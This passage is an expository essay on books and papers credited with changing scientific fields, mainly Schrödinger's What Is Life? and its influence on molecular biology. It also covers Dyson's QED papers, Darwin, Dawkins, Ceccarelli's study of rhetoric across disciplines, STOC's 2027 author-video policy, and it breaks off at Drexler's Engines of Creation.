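# Expository works that redirected scientific fields, from What Is Life? to Feynman diagrams

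## What an expository work can change in a science

An expository work is a text or lecture series that mainly explains, organises or argues for ideas rather than reporting new results. Textbooks, review articles, public lectures and popular science books are the familiar forms, but a journal paper can also be expository. Most such works help some students and then go out of print, but scientists and historians credit a few with bringing people into a field, spreading a technique, winning an argument, or changing which questions researchers thought it sensible to ask.

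Leah Ceccarelli, a scholar of rhetoric, studied some of these works in *Shaping Science with Rhetoric* (2001) and compared them to catalysts. In her account, two disciplines have little to do with each other until a book addresses both, and a new area of research forms that would otherwise have formed much later or never. Her examples were Theodosius Dobzhansky's *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944) and, as a failure, Edward O. Wilson's *Consilience* (1998). George Gopen, who reviewed the study for American Scientist (2002), observed that none of the three broke new scientific ground or tried to. Expository works are a wider class than Ceccarelli's, since a textbook or a technical paper can reshape a single discipline without connecting it to another. Calling a book a catalyst is also a strong claim, because it implies that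 the new area would not have formed as soon without the book, which is very hard to prove for most of the famous cases.

### Where explanation shades into discovery

The definition depends on the word "main", and two of the best-known cases strain it.

By 1948 physicists had two very different-looking versions of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrically charged particles interact. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger worked with field equations. Richard Feynman used line drawings, now called Feynman diagrams, in which each element stands for one factor in a quantum-mechanical calculation. In 1949 Freeman Dyson, then in his twenties, published the first proof that Schwinger's theory and Feynman's were equivalent. In a follow-up, *The S Matrix in Quantum Electrodynamics* (1949), Dyson gave detailed rules for calculating how electrons, positrons and photons scatter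 off one another. The answer is a series of corrections, each multiplied by a further power of the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137, so at first each correction matters less than the one before. The higher corrections tended to be infinite. Dyson showed that consistently redefining the electron's mass and charge removes these infinities, but he left open whether the whole series adds up to a finite answer.

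The papers did more than explain. They belong among expository works only because most physicists took from them a usable form of methods that other people had invented.

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) was an expository work that also contained a theory. In *Darwin's Origin of species, first edition (1859)*, Chancellor and van Wyhe distinguish Darwin's argument that species descended from earlier species by natural means from his argument that natural selection, the survival of individuals born with useful variations, was responsible for how they changed. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had already announced natural selection in a joint publication the year before, and the book was meant to persuade. In the closing chapter, reproduced in Darwin Online's *Recapitulation and Conclusion*, Darwin calls the whole volume "one long argument". Much of his evidence came from breeders,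 geologists and other naturalists.

The biologist Ernst Mayr later described Darwin's theory as a "novel integration of previously established facts". In *The power of theory in the life sciences*, Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026) quote the phrase to argue that Darwin's work belongs to theoretical biology. Their reading is fair, and it shows a limit of the definition of expository work, because arranging known facts so that one cause explains them all for the first time is itself a discovery.

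Richard Dawkins became famous for *The Selfish Gene* (1976), a book about evolution, but in *A Survival Machine* (1996) he says that its idea was not his and that he had done the most to promote it. Max Perutz, a pioneer of protein crystallography, thought the true parts of *What Is Life?* were unoriginal and said that people already knew most of the original parts were false, according to Chisholm (2014) in *Deep Reads*. If he was even half right, the book's influence cannot have come from its discoveries.

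### Four effects

The claim that a book changed a science can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

An expository work can affect recruitment, or who enters a field. *What Is Life? Revisited* (Nicholson, 2025) reports that James Watson, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins, who shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, each credited *What Is Life?* with influencing them. A book can also persuade newcomers to choose a different field.

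Method transfer is a work's effect on which techniques researchers can use and which they do use. These can differ, since a physicist may follow every line of a worked example and still never apply the technique to a new problem. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Dyson argued to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that Feynman's diagrams were "considerably easier to use, understand, and teach" than the alternatives.

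The simplest of the four changes is acceptance of a claim, when readers come to believe something they had doubted or never considered. A reader of the *Origin* could accept that species share ancestors while doubting that natural selection was the main cause of evolutionary change, so acceptance has to be checked separately for each claim in a book.

A frame is a way of describing a subject that makes some questions seem natural and others odd, and a work changes the frame when its readers start asking different questions about facts they already had. Dawkins described animals as machines that genes build to get themselves copied. Anyone who adopts that description has to explain how a trait was good for the genes that made it, rather than just call the trait vaguely advantageous. Biologists call this the gene's-eye view. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* points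 out that George Williams had laid it out before Dawkins did. Dawkins presented it as a new way of seeing standard Darwinism. Such a change of frame is harder to test than a claim, because two biologists with different frames may agree about the result of every experiment and differ only over which one to run next.

One work can have several of these effects at once. *The Selfish Gene* is famous for its frame, but it may also have recruited scientists. Yanai and Lercher (2016), in *Forty years of The Selfish Gene are not enough*, say that it inspired them, and generations of other scientists, to explore genetics and evolution. A work can also have one effect without another. For example, a book may draw gifted people into a field with an argument that they later find to be wrong.

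They also leave different traces. A new technique shows up in the methods other scientists use in their papers, and a claim shows up in what they assert in print. Recruitment shows up mostly in memoirs, where successful people look back on their youth. Historians quoted in *"Molecular Biology"—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* wonder whether molecular biologists simply gave their field prestigious founders.

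Transferring a method is difficult in a way that the other effects mostly are not, because part of any technique is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practicing with someone who has it and that is hard to pass on in writing alone. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who held that we know more than we can tell. A baker can write down the quantities and kneading time for a dough, but a beginner following the recipe will still not know when the dough feels right. In theoretical physics, the equivalent might be a sense of which terms in a long calculation one can safely drop, or the suspicion that an answer is wrong before anyone has found the mistake.

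A text can carry only the part of a technique that can be put into words, symbols and pictures. Physicists developed postdoctoral posts, temporary research jobs for people who have just finished a doctorate, partly to pass on the rest. These posts were still fairly rare in American physics after the Second World War, when roughly one new PhD in six took one, but their numbers then grew exponentially. MIT OpenCourseWare gives their purpose as fostering tacit knowledge, to supplement the "book learning" of the doctorate. So when a technique spreads soon after someone explains it in print, the people who take it up may have learned it from the text or from a colleague who was using the text.

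### The main cases

Participants or historians have claimed at least one of the four effects for each of the works below, though these claims may not always be correct.

| Work | What researchers already had | Effect claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Darwin, *On the Origin of Species*, 1859 | Facts about breeding, fossils and the distribution of species; earlier speculation that species change | Acceptance of a claim |
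| Erwin Schrödinger, *What Is Life?*, 1944 | Max Delbrück's 1935 model of the gene as a physical and chemical unit | Recruitment |
| Paul Samuelson, *Economics*, 1948 | John Maynard Keynes's 1936 theory of unemployment; the older theory of prices | Change of frame |
| Freeman Dyson, two papers on quantum electrodynamics, 1949 | Feynman's diagrams; the equations of Schwinger and Tomonaga | Method transfer |
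| Warren Weaver, essay in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, 1949 | Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels | Method transfer and change of frame, outside engineering |
| Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, *Perceptrons*, 1969 | Simple neural networks that learn from examples, and some of their limits | Acceptance of a claim; recruitment in reverse |
| Richard Dawkins, *The Selfish Gene*, 1976 | Work by William Hamilton and George Williams in the 1960s | Change of frame |
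| David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (the PDP volumes), 1986 | Layered neural networks; earlier derivations of the main method for training them | Recruitment and method transfer |
| Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, 1995 | Search, logic, probability and machine learning, largely in separate literatures | Change of frame |

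*Perceptrons* and the PDP volumes are both about neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. *Perceptrons* is an unusual entry because people claim that it caused researchers and funding to leave the subject. It also fits the definition of an expository work only loosely, as Dyson's papers do, because Minsky and Papert proved new theorems in it.

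### AI alignment, and a conference that asks for explanations

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. An alignment explainer is an expository work about AI alignment, such as a book, essay, course or tutorial. People in the field call this kind of writing "distillation", which Raemon defined on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020 as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. Raemon draws on Chris Olah, the founder of the online journal Distill, who argued that a field that explains its ideas badly accumulates "research debt", much as programmers accumulate technical debt when they write quick code that causes trouble later.

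Explanation has usually earned less credit than discovery, perhaps partly because whoever proved a theorem could generally explain it. With AI, that is becoming less reliable. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its program committee of 99 researchers gave the reasons in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026). According to the committee, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the motivation for studying it. Authors who work that way would probably be unable to answer basic questions after a talk, and the committee sees the conference as a place to meet and learn as well as a way to select papers.

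The committee also expected a sharp rise in submissions. STOC's two previous editions drew about 800 each, and the committee thought a reasonable guess for 2027 was 1,200 to 1,600, or many more without new rules. It therefore limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission and made the papers public. STOC's public list still has 1,665 papers.

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, videos should run 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one listed author on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides or edit the recording, but a human author has to give the talk. The speaker should explain the problem, why it matters, the ideas behind the proofs, and what was difficult. The video may not introduce a new claim, correct an error or supply a proof missing from the paper. If the authors don't upload a video by the deadline, the paper counts as withdrawn.

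It is less clear how much the explanation counts. The committee says that it is still judging the paper, not the video, and that reviewers need not watch. Yet the instructions also allow a reviewer to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that the conference has asked authors for videos since 2020, at first because of COVID, and that people who could not travel used them to see the talks. The 2027 videos are private and only for reviewers, who use them mainly to check that authors understand their own results. The rules therefore treat explanation as evidence of understanding, and give no credit for explaining someone else's theorem well. The committee describes all the new policies as experiments and intends to revise them based on what works.

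## How What Is Life? drew physicists into biology

Erwin Schrödinger, an Austrian physicist who shared the 1933 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on quantum mechanics, had no training in biology when he wrote *What Is Life?*. He had given up his chair in Berlin in protest at the Nazis and eventually settled in Ireland at the new Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies. The law required the institute to hold public lectures every year, and for 1943 Schrödinger chose the relation between physics and the living cell as his subject.

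Schrödinger spoke on three Fridays in February at Trinity College, Dublin. According to Nicholson, so many people tried to get in that he had to repeat each lecture the following Monday. His audience of about 400 included the Irish prime minister, Éamon de Valera, along with diplomats, socialites and artists. Schrödinger's wife wrote to a friend that people came an hour early with newspapers and sweets, as if to an opera premiere. Schrödinger had warned them that the subject was difficult and that he could not call the lectures popular, but he noted that most of them kept coming.

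An Irish publisher had produced the final proofs of *What Is Life?* when it objected to the epilogue, in which Schrödinger drew on Hindu philosophy in a way that seemed to reject Christianity. He refused to cut it, and the publisher dropped the book. Cambridge University Press published it in December 1944, with only 91 small pages and fewer than ten equations. Within three years the press had arranged translations into Italian, German, Swedish, Spanish, French and Hungarian, and by 1948 scientific journals and the popular press had printed at least 65 reviews. In *'What is Life?' Fiction, Not Science*, Perutz put total sales by 1987 at about 100,000 copies.

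### The puzzle of the stable gene

Schrödinger started from the fact that most physical laws describe averages over enormous numbers of atoms, because heat keeps individual atoms moving at random. For example, a coloured substance spreads evenly through a dish of water even though each of its molecules wanders without direction, because more molecules wander out of the crowded side than out of the less crowded one.

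Such averages are reliable only when the numbers are large. If a law depends on n particles, chance deviations are typically about √n, or 1/√n of the total. With 100 particles the deviation is about 10, or 10%. With 1,000,000 it is about 1,000, or 0.1%. Schrödinger remarked that even an error of one part in a thousand is not especially good for a law of nature. On this reasoning, an organism should need a vast number of atoms for every process that has to run reliably.

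Genes did not seem to fit the square-root rule. The geneticist Cyril Darlington counted about 2,000 dark bands along a fruit fly chromosome and suspected that they marked the separate genes. If so, a gene was about the size of a cube 30 millionths of a millimetre across, with room for at most a few million atoms. Estimates from X-ray experiments lowered the number to about 1,000 atoms, so by the rule a gene's behaviour should have been off by several percent at any moment.

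Yet genes hardly change. Schrödinger's example was the Habsburg lip, a disfigurement visible in portraits of the Austrian dynasty from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth. The family had passed on the responsible gene for three centuries at body temperature without heat disrupting it.

Schrödinger found his explanation in quantum mechanics. A small group of atoms can have only certain fixed amounts of energy, and to get from one stable arrangement to another it usually has to pass through arrangements of higher energy. Heat must by chance supply enough energy to carry the atoms over this barrier. The average waiting time is

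t = τe^(W/kT)

where W is the height of the barrier, T is the absolute temperature and k is a constant, so that kT measures the typical energy of heat motion. The factor τ is roughly the time of one atomic vibration, about 10⁻¹³ or 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Because W/kT is in the exponent, modest changes in it have huge effects. If the barrier is 30 times kT, the arrangement lasts about a tenth of a second. At 50 times kT it lasts 16 months, and at 60 times it lasts 30,000 years.

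Ordinary chemical bonds provide barriers of this height, so a gene could be stable with very few atoms if they formed a single molecule. Schrödinger argued that the same forces hold together a molecule and a solid crystal. A mutation would be a rare jump over the barrier into a different arrangement of atoms, which would explain why mutations appear suddenly, without intermediate forms. The formula also implies that warming should speed up mutation more in stable genes than in unstable ones, as experiments on fruit flies had found.

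Schrödinger proposed that a gene is an "aperiodic crystal", a solid in which the pattern does not repeat and each group of atoms has its own role. He compared an ordinary crystal to wallpaper and an aperiodic one to a Raphael tapestry. The arrangement of the atoms would form a "code-script" containing the whole plan of the organism's development. An ordinary crystal could not carry much of a plan because it repeats the same pattern. The two signs of Morse code, in groups of up to four, give 30 combinations. Five signs in groups of up to 25 would give about 370 quadrillion, so a tiny structure could have enough possible arrangements to specify an organism.

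Schrödinger concluded that an organism is more like a clock than a gas because its order comes from a solid structure rather than from statistical averages. He did not know how the order in the gene produced the order in the body. Although his book became famous for drawing physicists into biology, he expected the answer to come from biochemistry "under the guidance of physiology and genetics".

### What Schrödinger took from others

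Much of this came from a 1935 German paper by the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer and Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist who was moving into biology. X-rays caused mutations in direct proportion to the dose, which suggested that a single hit was enough to cause one. Delbrück could estimate from the mutation rate that the target was about ten atoms long in each direction, which gave Schrödinger his figure of 1,000 atoms. Delbrück also supplied the model of mutation as a rearrangement of atoms, and the example of the waiting times. Schrödinger openly credited him, naming a chapter after Delbrück's model and writing that if it failed, "we would have to give up further attempts".

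The paper had appeared in a journal that closed after three issues, and Delbrück later called its publication there "a funeral first class". In *Physics and the riddle of life*, Perutz (1987) considered the chief merit of Schrödinger's book to be its rescue of this paper from obscurity.

Schrödinger departed from the paper on one important point. The paper ends by rejecting the idea that single genes set off the steps of development, and gives that role to the whole cell. Nicholson traces Schrödinger's opposite view to the American geneticist Hermann Muller, who had argued in 1929 that the gene was the basis of life. Schrödinger's notebook shows that he studied Muller's paper while preparing a talk in 1933, although he never cites Muller in the book. In 1936 Muller also told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that geneticists could not analyse the gene any further by themselves, and asked physicists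 to volunteer.

In *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger introduced the word "code" to genetics and argued from physics that something like a code had to exist. The idea of a molecular gene and the invitation to physicists to work on biology were both older.

### Who came, and when they said so

Nicholson collects tributes to the book from leading figures in molecular biology, the study of life through the structure of its large molecules. Dated tributes from four of the best known are below.

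| Scientist | Before molecular biology | Date of statement | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice Wilkins | Physicist who worked on the atomic bomb | 1962, Nobel lecture | He had lost some interest in physics, partly because of the bomb, and the book encouraged him to move into biology |
| Francis Crick | Physicist who worked on naval mines | 1965, in print | The book attracted people who might otherwise never have entered biology |
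| James Watson | Student in Chicago who planned to be a naturalist | 1966 and 1993 | It turned him towards the gene; without it he would have spent his life studying birds |
| Seymour Benzer | Physicist | 1979, in a history based on interviews | He had a latent interest in biology, and the book "turned me on" in about 1946 |

*What Is Life?* moved Watson from one part of biology to another, so he does not count among the physicists it drew into the field. All of these statements came at least 18 years after the book's publication, when molecular biology was already a success.

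The historian Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1985 that the tributes were a way for the new field to gain legitimacy. In her view, Schrödinger made an ideal ancestor for three reasons. He was a respected revolutionary, and molecular biologists wanted to look both revolutionary and respectable. He reasoned from physical principles without worrying much about chemical details, as they hoped to do. And because he had died, he could not object that he had neither foreseen molecular biology nor cared about it. The dates fit her last point, since Schrödinger died in 1961 and Wilkins gave his Nobel lecture the following year.

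Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, wrote in 1990 that Schrödinger's legacy owed little to the usefulness of his biological arguments and much to "disciplinary politics". In 2000, Lily Kay, a historian of molecular biology, described the tributes as part of a story about a founding father.

Nicholson accepts that biologists used Schrödinger's prestige in the 1960s, but denies that they discovered his importance only then. His best evidence is a letter that Crick sent to Schrödinger on 12 August 1953, a few months after Crick and Watson published the double helix structure of DNA. Pietzsch quotes the letter in *Perspectives*, an essay for the Nobel Prize website. Crick wrote that he and Watson had discussed how they entered molecular biology and found that "we had both been influenced by your little book". He enclosed their papers and added that "aperiodic crystal" looked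 likely to become a very apt term.

Crick's letter to Schrödinger was little known for a long time. In January 2015 the zoologist Matthew Cobb, who was correcting the proofs of his own book on the genetic code, said that he had not heard of it and that Robert Olby's biography of Crick did not mention it. The letter is better evidence than the later tributes because Crick wrote it privately, while Schrödinger was still alive, though a polite letter to a famous physicist may exaggerate. It is mainly about how Crick and Watson came into the field. Crick says that their structure suited Schrödinger's phrase, which doesn't mean the phrase helped them find it.

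In 1946 the physicist George Gamow organised a conference in Washington on the physics of living matter, and the guests included Niels Bohr, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and Leo Szilard. According to a 1989 biography of Schrödinger, Delbrück opened it by saying that *What Is Life?* had brought them together. Most of these men never became biologists, although Szilard did. By 1953 Gamow was joking in a popular book that physicists had caught a biological disease and were spending their time breeding bacteria.

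### Why else physicists might have moved

Many physicists had reasons to leave physics besides What Is Life?. Wilkins named the bomb as one of his, and others described a general malaise among physical scientists just after the war. The book could give them a problem to work on, but they also needed jobs. In 1946 John Randall was setting up a biophysics laboratory at King's College London and wanted physicists to work on biological problems. According to Pietzsch, Wilkins eagerly took the opportunity.

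Molecular biology would have had physicists in it even without *What Is Life?*, since some of the people and some of the money arrived before the book. Delbrück had turned to biology in the 1930s because of Bohr's ideas, not Schrödinger's. Warren Weaver directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity, from 1932 to 1954. He funded much of the research from which molecular biology grew, and coined the field's name in 1938.

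*What Is Life?* most likely influenced where physicists went once they had decided to leave physics. Wilkins had written his doctorate on how electrons move through crystals, so the book's description of the gene as a kind of crystal connected biology to something he already understood. He later told Olby that the book probably would not have had the same effect if Schrödinger had written as an expert on the chemistry of large molecules. Crick had planned to stay in military research until he read it, according to Pietzsch, though he thought some of its arguments were flawed.

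Perutz is perhaps the most persuasive witness to the influence of *What Is Life?*, because he thought badly of its science but still wrote that it drew several of the brightest physicists into molecular biology. The evidence supports little more than "several", because it concerns named individuals and doesn't show how many physicists changed fields or how many would have done so anyway.

### Whether the ideas mattered

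Linus Pauling, one of the leading chemists of the twentieth century, wrote in 1987 that Schrödinger "made no contribution to our understanding of life". He mainly objected to a short passage in *What Is Life?* about how organisms avoid decay. Schrödinger had said that they feed on "negative entropy", meaning that they take in order from their surroundings and give off disorder. Pauling thought this was vague and wanted him to use free energy, the energy available to do work. Schrödinger had already conceded in a note to a later edition that he would have done so if he had been writing only for physicists. His argument about the gene does not depend on the passage.

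Perutz's objections are more damaging. He complained that the book's genetics was out of date and that Schrödinger had ignored George Beadle and Edward Tatum's 1941 proposal that each gene controls one enzyme. He also thought that anyone who knew enough chemistry would see little paradox in the gene's stability. Schrödinger partly agreed, writing that few biologists would dispute that a gene was a molecule, but he wanted to show that quantum mechanics explained why molecules are stable.

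Delbrück found a gap in the argument in his 1945 review of the book. Schrödinger first treats random fluctuations as a fatal problem for the cell, but he solves it only for the gene and seems to forget the rest of the cell. Even if a gene is perfectly stable, heat still jostles the molecules that have to read and copy it.

Later discoveries confirmed part of Schrödinger's picture. Strong chemical bonds hold each strand of DNA together, and the sequence of its units does not simply repeat. But he wrongly guessed that genes were made of protein, and bonds alone do not account for the faithful copying that impressed him. As the cell copies its DNA, enzymes that need a continuous supply of energy select the right units and remove mistakes, cutting the error rate from about one in 10,000 to about one in a billion.

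Nicholson thinks Schrödinger's argument was influential even though it was partly mistaken. He sees the true successor to Schrödinger's code-script, a full set of instructions for making an organism, in the "genetic program" that the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed in 1961. They described the genome as containing both the plans for the cell's proteins and the means of carrying them out. Schrödinger had likewise called chromosomes "architect's plan and builder's craft - in one". Nicholson does not rely on the usual claim that Schrödinger predicted the genetic code, since that code is a set of rules for translating groups of three DNA units into the building blocks of proteins, not a full set of instructions for making an organism.

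Monod is the best case for direct influence. He trained as a biologist and at first explained regularities such as the growth of bacterial cultures in statistical terms, but later came to see the cell as a precise machine. In unpublished notes for lectures at Harvard in 1958, he credited Schrödinger with emphasising the stability and rigidity of the cell's large molecules. He mentioned Schrödinger again when he wrote that the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins, seemed to work "like a clock or a precision machine tool". He wrote these notes before the public tributes to the book and did not intend them as a history of his field. The historian Laurent Loison, who studied Monod's papers, concluded in 2015 that the book had profoundly affected his thinking.

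Nicholson regards much of this influence as unfortunate because molecular biologists came to picture the cell as a machine with rigid, exactly fitting parts and paid too little attention to random motion. More recent work has found that many proteins keep switching between shapes, that some have no fixed shape at all, and that most can bind to more than one kind of partner. Ribosomes move in random steps with a bias in one direction. Biologists still draw the cell's chemical pathways like circuit boards, although the proteins have no fixed connections between them.

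In Nicholson's account, Schrödinger wanted the gene to be rigid before he knew much biology. Bohr and the physicist Pascual Jordan had suggested that quantum theory might help explain life and free will. Schrödinger thought this was nonsense and hoped to show that living things were strictly determined. Around June 1943 he wrote to Darlington that what needed explaining about living matter was its "incredibly strict determinacy". When a colleague recommended more biology papers, he replied angrily that he could not read the entire literature.

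The evidence that Schrödinger gave this picture to biology as a whole is much weaker than the evidence about Monod. The idea that biological molecules fit together like a lock and key dates from 1894, and Pauling turned it into a general theory in the 1940s without any help from Schrödinger, as Nicholson acknowledges. X-ray crystallography, the main method for finding the shapes of large molecules, may also have encouraged biologists to think of them as rigid. Monod does not cite *What Is Life?* in *Chance and Necessity*, his book about the philosophy of biology. Nicholson thinks Schrödinger's message had become too familiar to need a reference, which is possible but hard to check. He also says that Schrödinger was not the main cause of the change, and he only speculates that *What Is Life?* gave biologists permission to ignore randomness.

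Keller's complaint that the book gave researchers no useful suggestions is therefore hard to dismiss, although two of Gamow's younger colleagues at Los Alamos wrote a paper in 1950 after discussing the book with him. Its intellectual influence on Monod is well documented, and its influence on the language of codes and programs is plausible. Schrödinger was probably one of several sources for the wider mechanical view of the cell. When Nicholson criticised that view in a talk at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the 94-year-old Watson was in the audience and was appalled. This reassured Nicholson that someone did hold the view he was attacking.

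## Writing for two disciplines at once

Schrödinger needed physicists to take biology seriously and biologists to listen to a physicist. Writing for two such audiences is harder than writing a textbook. Each group judges the book by its own standards and watches for signs that the writer wants its field to serve the other. The writer has to give both groups a reason to learn from each other, in words both understand, without suggesting that either has been wasting its time.

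Ceccarelli's *Shaping Science with Rhetoric* compares how Dobzhansky, Schrödinger and Wilson tried to write for two disciplines at once. She examines the wording of their books to explain why they succeeded or failed, and uses reviews and later scientific papers as evidence of how readers responded.

### An image that crossed between fields

In the 1930s geneticists and naturalists both studied how species change, but on different scales. Geneticists worked with genes in the laboratory, while naturalists looked at the broad effects of natural selection. John Lyne says in his review of *Shaping Science with Rhetoric* that each side thought it understood the mechanism better. Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had worked out a mathematical theory that could reconcile the two sides, but it had not yet reached many of the biologists who would have to accept it.

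Theodosius Dobzhansky was one of the few people both sides trusted. He had studied ladybird populations in the Soviet Union before joining a leading fruit fly laboratory in New York in 1927. He was no expert in mathematics. According to Dietrich and Skipper's *A Shifting Terrain* (2012), his *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937) relied heavily on a picture that Wright had devised for general biologists at a 1932 congress.

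Wright started with all the combinations of gene variants an organism could have. If each gene comes in two forms, two genes allow four combinations and five genes allow 32. Wright put the actual number at around 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He imagined these combinations spread out on a plane and drew contour lines over them, as on a hiking map. Height represented fitness, which is roughly how well organisms with those genes survive and reproduce.

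Natural selection pushes a population uphill toward higher fitness, so the population can get stuck on a low peak, separated from a higher one by a valley. Wright's solution was a species divided into small, partly isolated local groups. Chance can carry one group across the valley, selection then moves it up the new peak, and migrants spread its genes to the other groups.

Ceccarelli calls this kind of image a "conceptual chiasmus", after the figure of speech that repeats words in reverse order, as in "eat to live, don't live to eat". The writer gets readers in each field to think about a problem in the other field's terms. In her account of the landscape, quoted in Gopen's review in American Scientist, geneticists who thought about gene frequencies would now imagine populations moving through space, and naturalists who thought about populations in their habitats would imagine gene frequencies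 changing. Wright's theory also gave an important role to local races, which naturalists knew well.

The picture was open to doubt. Fisher told Wright in 1931 that there would be few separate peaks when many genes were involved. A peak has to be higher than its surroundings in every direction, and the more directions there are, the more likely one of them leads up. Wright's map also has no labels on its horizontal axes, probably because two axes cannot measure differences in thousands of genes.

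Dobzhansky nevertheless reprinted the diagrams in all three editions of his book, and Wright taught from the book in Chicago until 1954. Dietrich and Skipper find versions of the landscape in almost every major evolution textbook since 1937. Petkov (2015) argues that in those years the landscape mainly provided a common framework for very different facts, and that its value did not depend only on how well the models behind it described evolution. This supports Ceccarelli's reading, since biologists could share the picture while disagreeing about the number of peaks.

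### A phrase with two meanings

The other device Ceccarelli identifies is a deliberately ambiguous phrase, which she calls a "polysemous textual construction". Her main example is Schrödinger's statement that living matter obeys the known laws of physics but probably also involves "other laws of physics" not yet discovered. He wrote that these would be just as much a part of physics as the old ones once they were known.

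Readers who believed that physics would eventually explain life could stress the word "physics", while those who thought life was special could stress "other" and conclude that present-day physics was not enough. Both groups could agree that physicists should study cells. *A masterpiece in a new genre*, Ceccarelli's earlier article on the book, describes it as writing meant to form a community and says that critics misjudge it if they expect it to establish truths.

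Gopen points out that the phrase only appears to settle the disagreement. Whether that matters depends on the writer's purpose. An ambiguous phrase is enough to persuade two people to enter the same field, but not enough for them to work out which experiment to run. *Explaining ambiguity in scientific language* (Sterner, 2022) describes a broader disagreement about ambiguity in science, between people who want computers to read scientific papers, and usually treat multiple meanings as a defect, and historians and philosophers who have found them useful.

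### Why *Consilience* angered the readers it needed

Edward O. Wilson, a Harvard biologist, wanted to unite the natural sciences with the social sciences and humanities. Ceccarelli's *Uniting Biology and the Social Sciences* (2001) lists 20 negative reviews of his book *Consilience*, including one by Freeman Dyson. Wilson told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was surprised by how much resistance his idea had met.

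Ceccarelli puts part of the blame on Wilson's open reductionism. Wilson argued that everything we can observe, including social institutions, ultimately comes down to the laws of physics. Dale Jamieson noted in his review for Issues in Science and Technology that reductionism had been a minority view among philosophers of science for at least a generation, because hardly anyone had managed to carry out the reductions. Schrödinger had left room for readers who doubted that known physics could explain life, but a sociologist who accepted Wilson's thesis had to concede that physics would in principle explain everything sociology did.

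Wilson also described cooperation between disciplines in terms of war. According to Ceccarelli, most of his metaphors for it describe one territory conquering another. He compared the dispute between biologists and social scientists to the battles of Verdun and the Somme, and he called sociology the "stronghold" of the mistaken view that culture is independent of biology. He also rejected the opposite error, that genes fix human behaviour, but did not attribute it to any discipline.

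Wilson was gentler in other passages, where he called the border between the sciences and the humanities unexplored land that both sides should enter together. Quillette's *At the Intersection of Art and Science* (2020) quotes his assurance that scientists "are not conquistadors out to melt the Inca gold". But just after inviting both sides to explore, he said he already knew roughly what they would find. In his view, genes hold culture on a leash that may be long or short but never breaks.

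Ceccarelli thinks that Wilson meant both the harsh and the gentle passages, but that the combination made him look two-faced. Schrödinger's readers could take a single ambiguous phrase in whichever sense they liked, while Wilson's had to choose between conflicting passages, and many believed the harsher ones.

The book did find some support. Holmes (2017) says it became the rallying cry of scholars who interpret literature and the other arts as expressions of evolved biology. Wilson had not started that movement, and his earlier work was already central to it, so this is mostly evidence that he encouraged people who agreed with him.

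### Whether the wording decided the outcome

Ceccarelli compares *Consilience* with Dobzhansky's *Mankind Evolving* (1962), which also urged social scientists to learn from genetics. The two authors held similar views about how genes, environment and culture interact, and used some of the same examples. But Dobzhansky wrote that genes and culture had evolved "hand in hand", and he criticised both the anthropologist Leslie White for overrating culture and Darlington, the geneticist whose estimate of gene size Schrödinger had used, for overrating heredity. Ceccarelli cites 16 reviews of *Mankind Evolving*, all favourable, and seven of them use the word "balance".

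The comparison between *Mankind Evolving* and Wilson's *Consilience* is unusually close to a controlled experiment, but the two books appeared 36 years apart. Ceccarelli concedes that genetics and sociology had more equal institutional power in 1962. By 1998 the Human Genome Project was under way, and social scientists had more reason to fear a takeover. Good reviews are also weaker evidence of a book's influence than a change in the field. If *Mankind Evolving* had united biology with the social sciences, Wilson would not have needed to call for the same union in 1998.

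Gopen objects that Ceccarelli says little about prose style or the authors' reputations. Reputation probably mattered a great deal. Dobzhansky had credibility with both audiences, and Schrödinger had a Nobel Prize. Wilson was famous too, but Slingerland and Collard, who support his project, say his work had provoked an intense backlash among humanists since the 1970s, so some of them may have judged *Consilience* before reading it.

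Others may have rejected it because they thought it was wrong, an objection that more tactful wording would not have answered. Electronic Book Review's *Consilience Revisited* criticizes Wilson for describing the nineteenth century as a time when intellectuals lost faith in science, although historians of science have called it "the Age of Science".

The history of the landscape image gives some evidence that timing matters. Armand Janet, a French engineer interested in insects, presented a diagram like Wright's at a zoology congress in 1895. His species moved along a curved surface, with selection pulling them into the valleys like gravity. Dietrich and Skipper say that Janet's diagram had almost no influence and that Wright developed his independently. Janet was writing before the rise of genetics, so his diagram could not have connected naturalists with geneticists however well he explained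 it. Funding matters too, and the Rockefeller Foundation was already paying for the kind of biology that Schrödinger's readers later entered.

Ceccarelli's explanation is most convincing as an account of why *Consilience* made a difficult task harder, but the evidence doesn't show that better wording would have been enough.

### How scientists took over the word "nanotechnology"

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) failed in a different way. It became famous and drew scientists into the new field of nanotechnology, which later received billions of dollars in funding, but the field did not adopt Drexler's programme.

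Drexler, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed "molecular assemblers", machines that would build things by positioning molecules precisely. Some could also build copies of themselves. He had published the basic idea in a scientific journal in 1981, and the book explained it to the public. He predicted abundant goods, much longer lives and space colonies, but warned that replicating machines might run out of control and turn the Earth into "gray goo".

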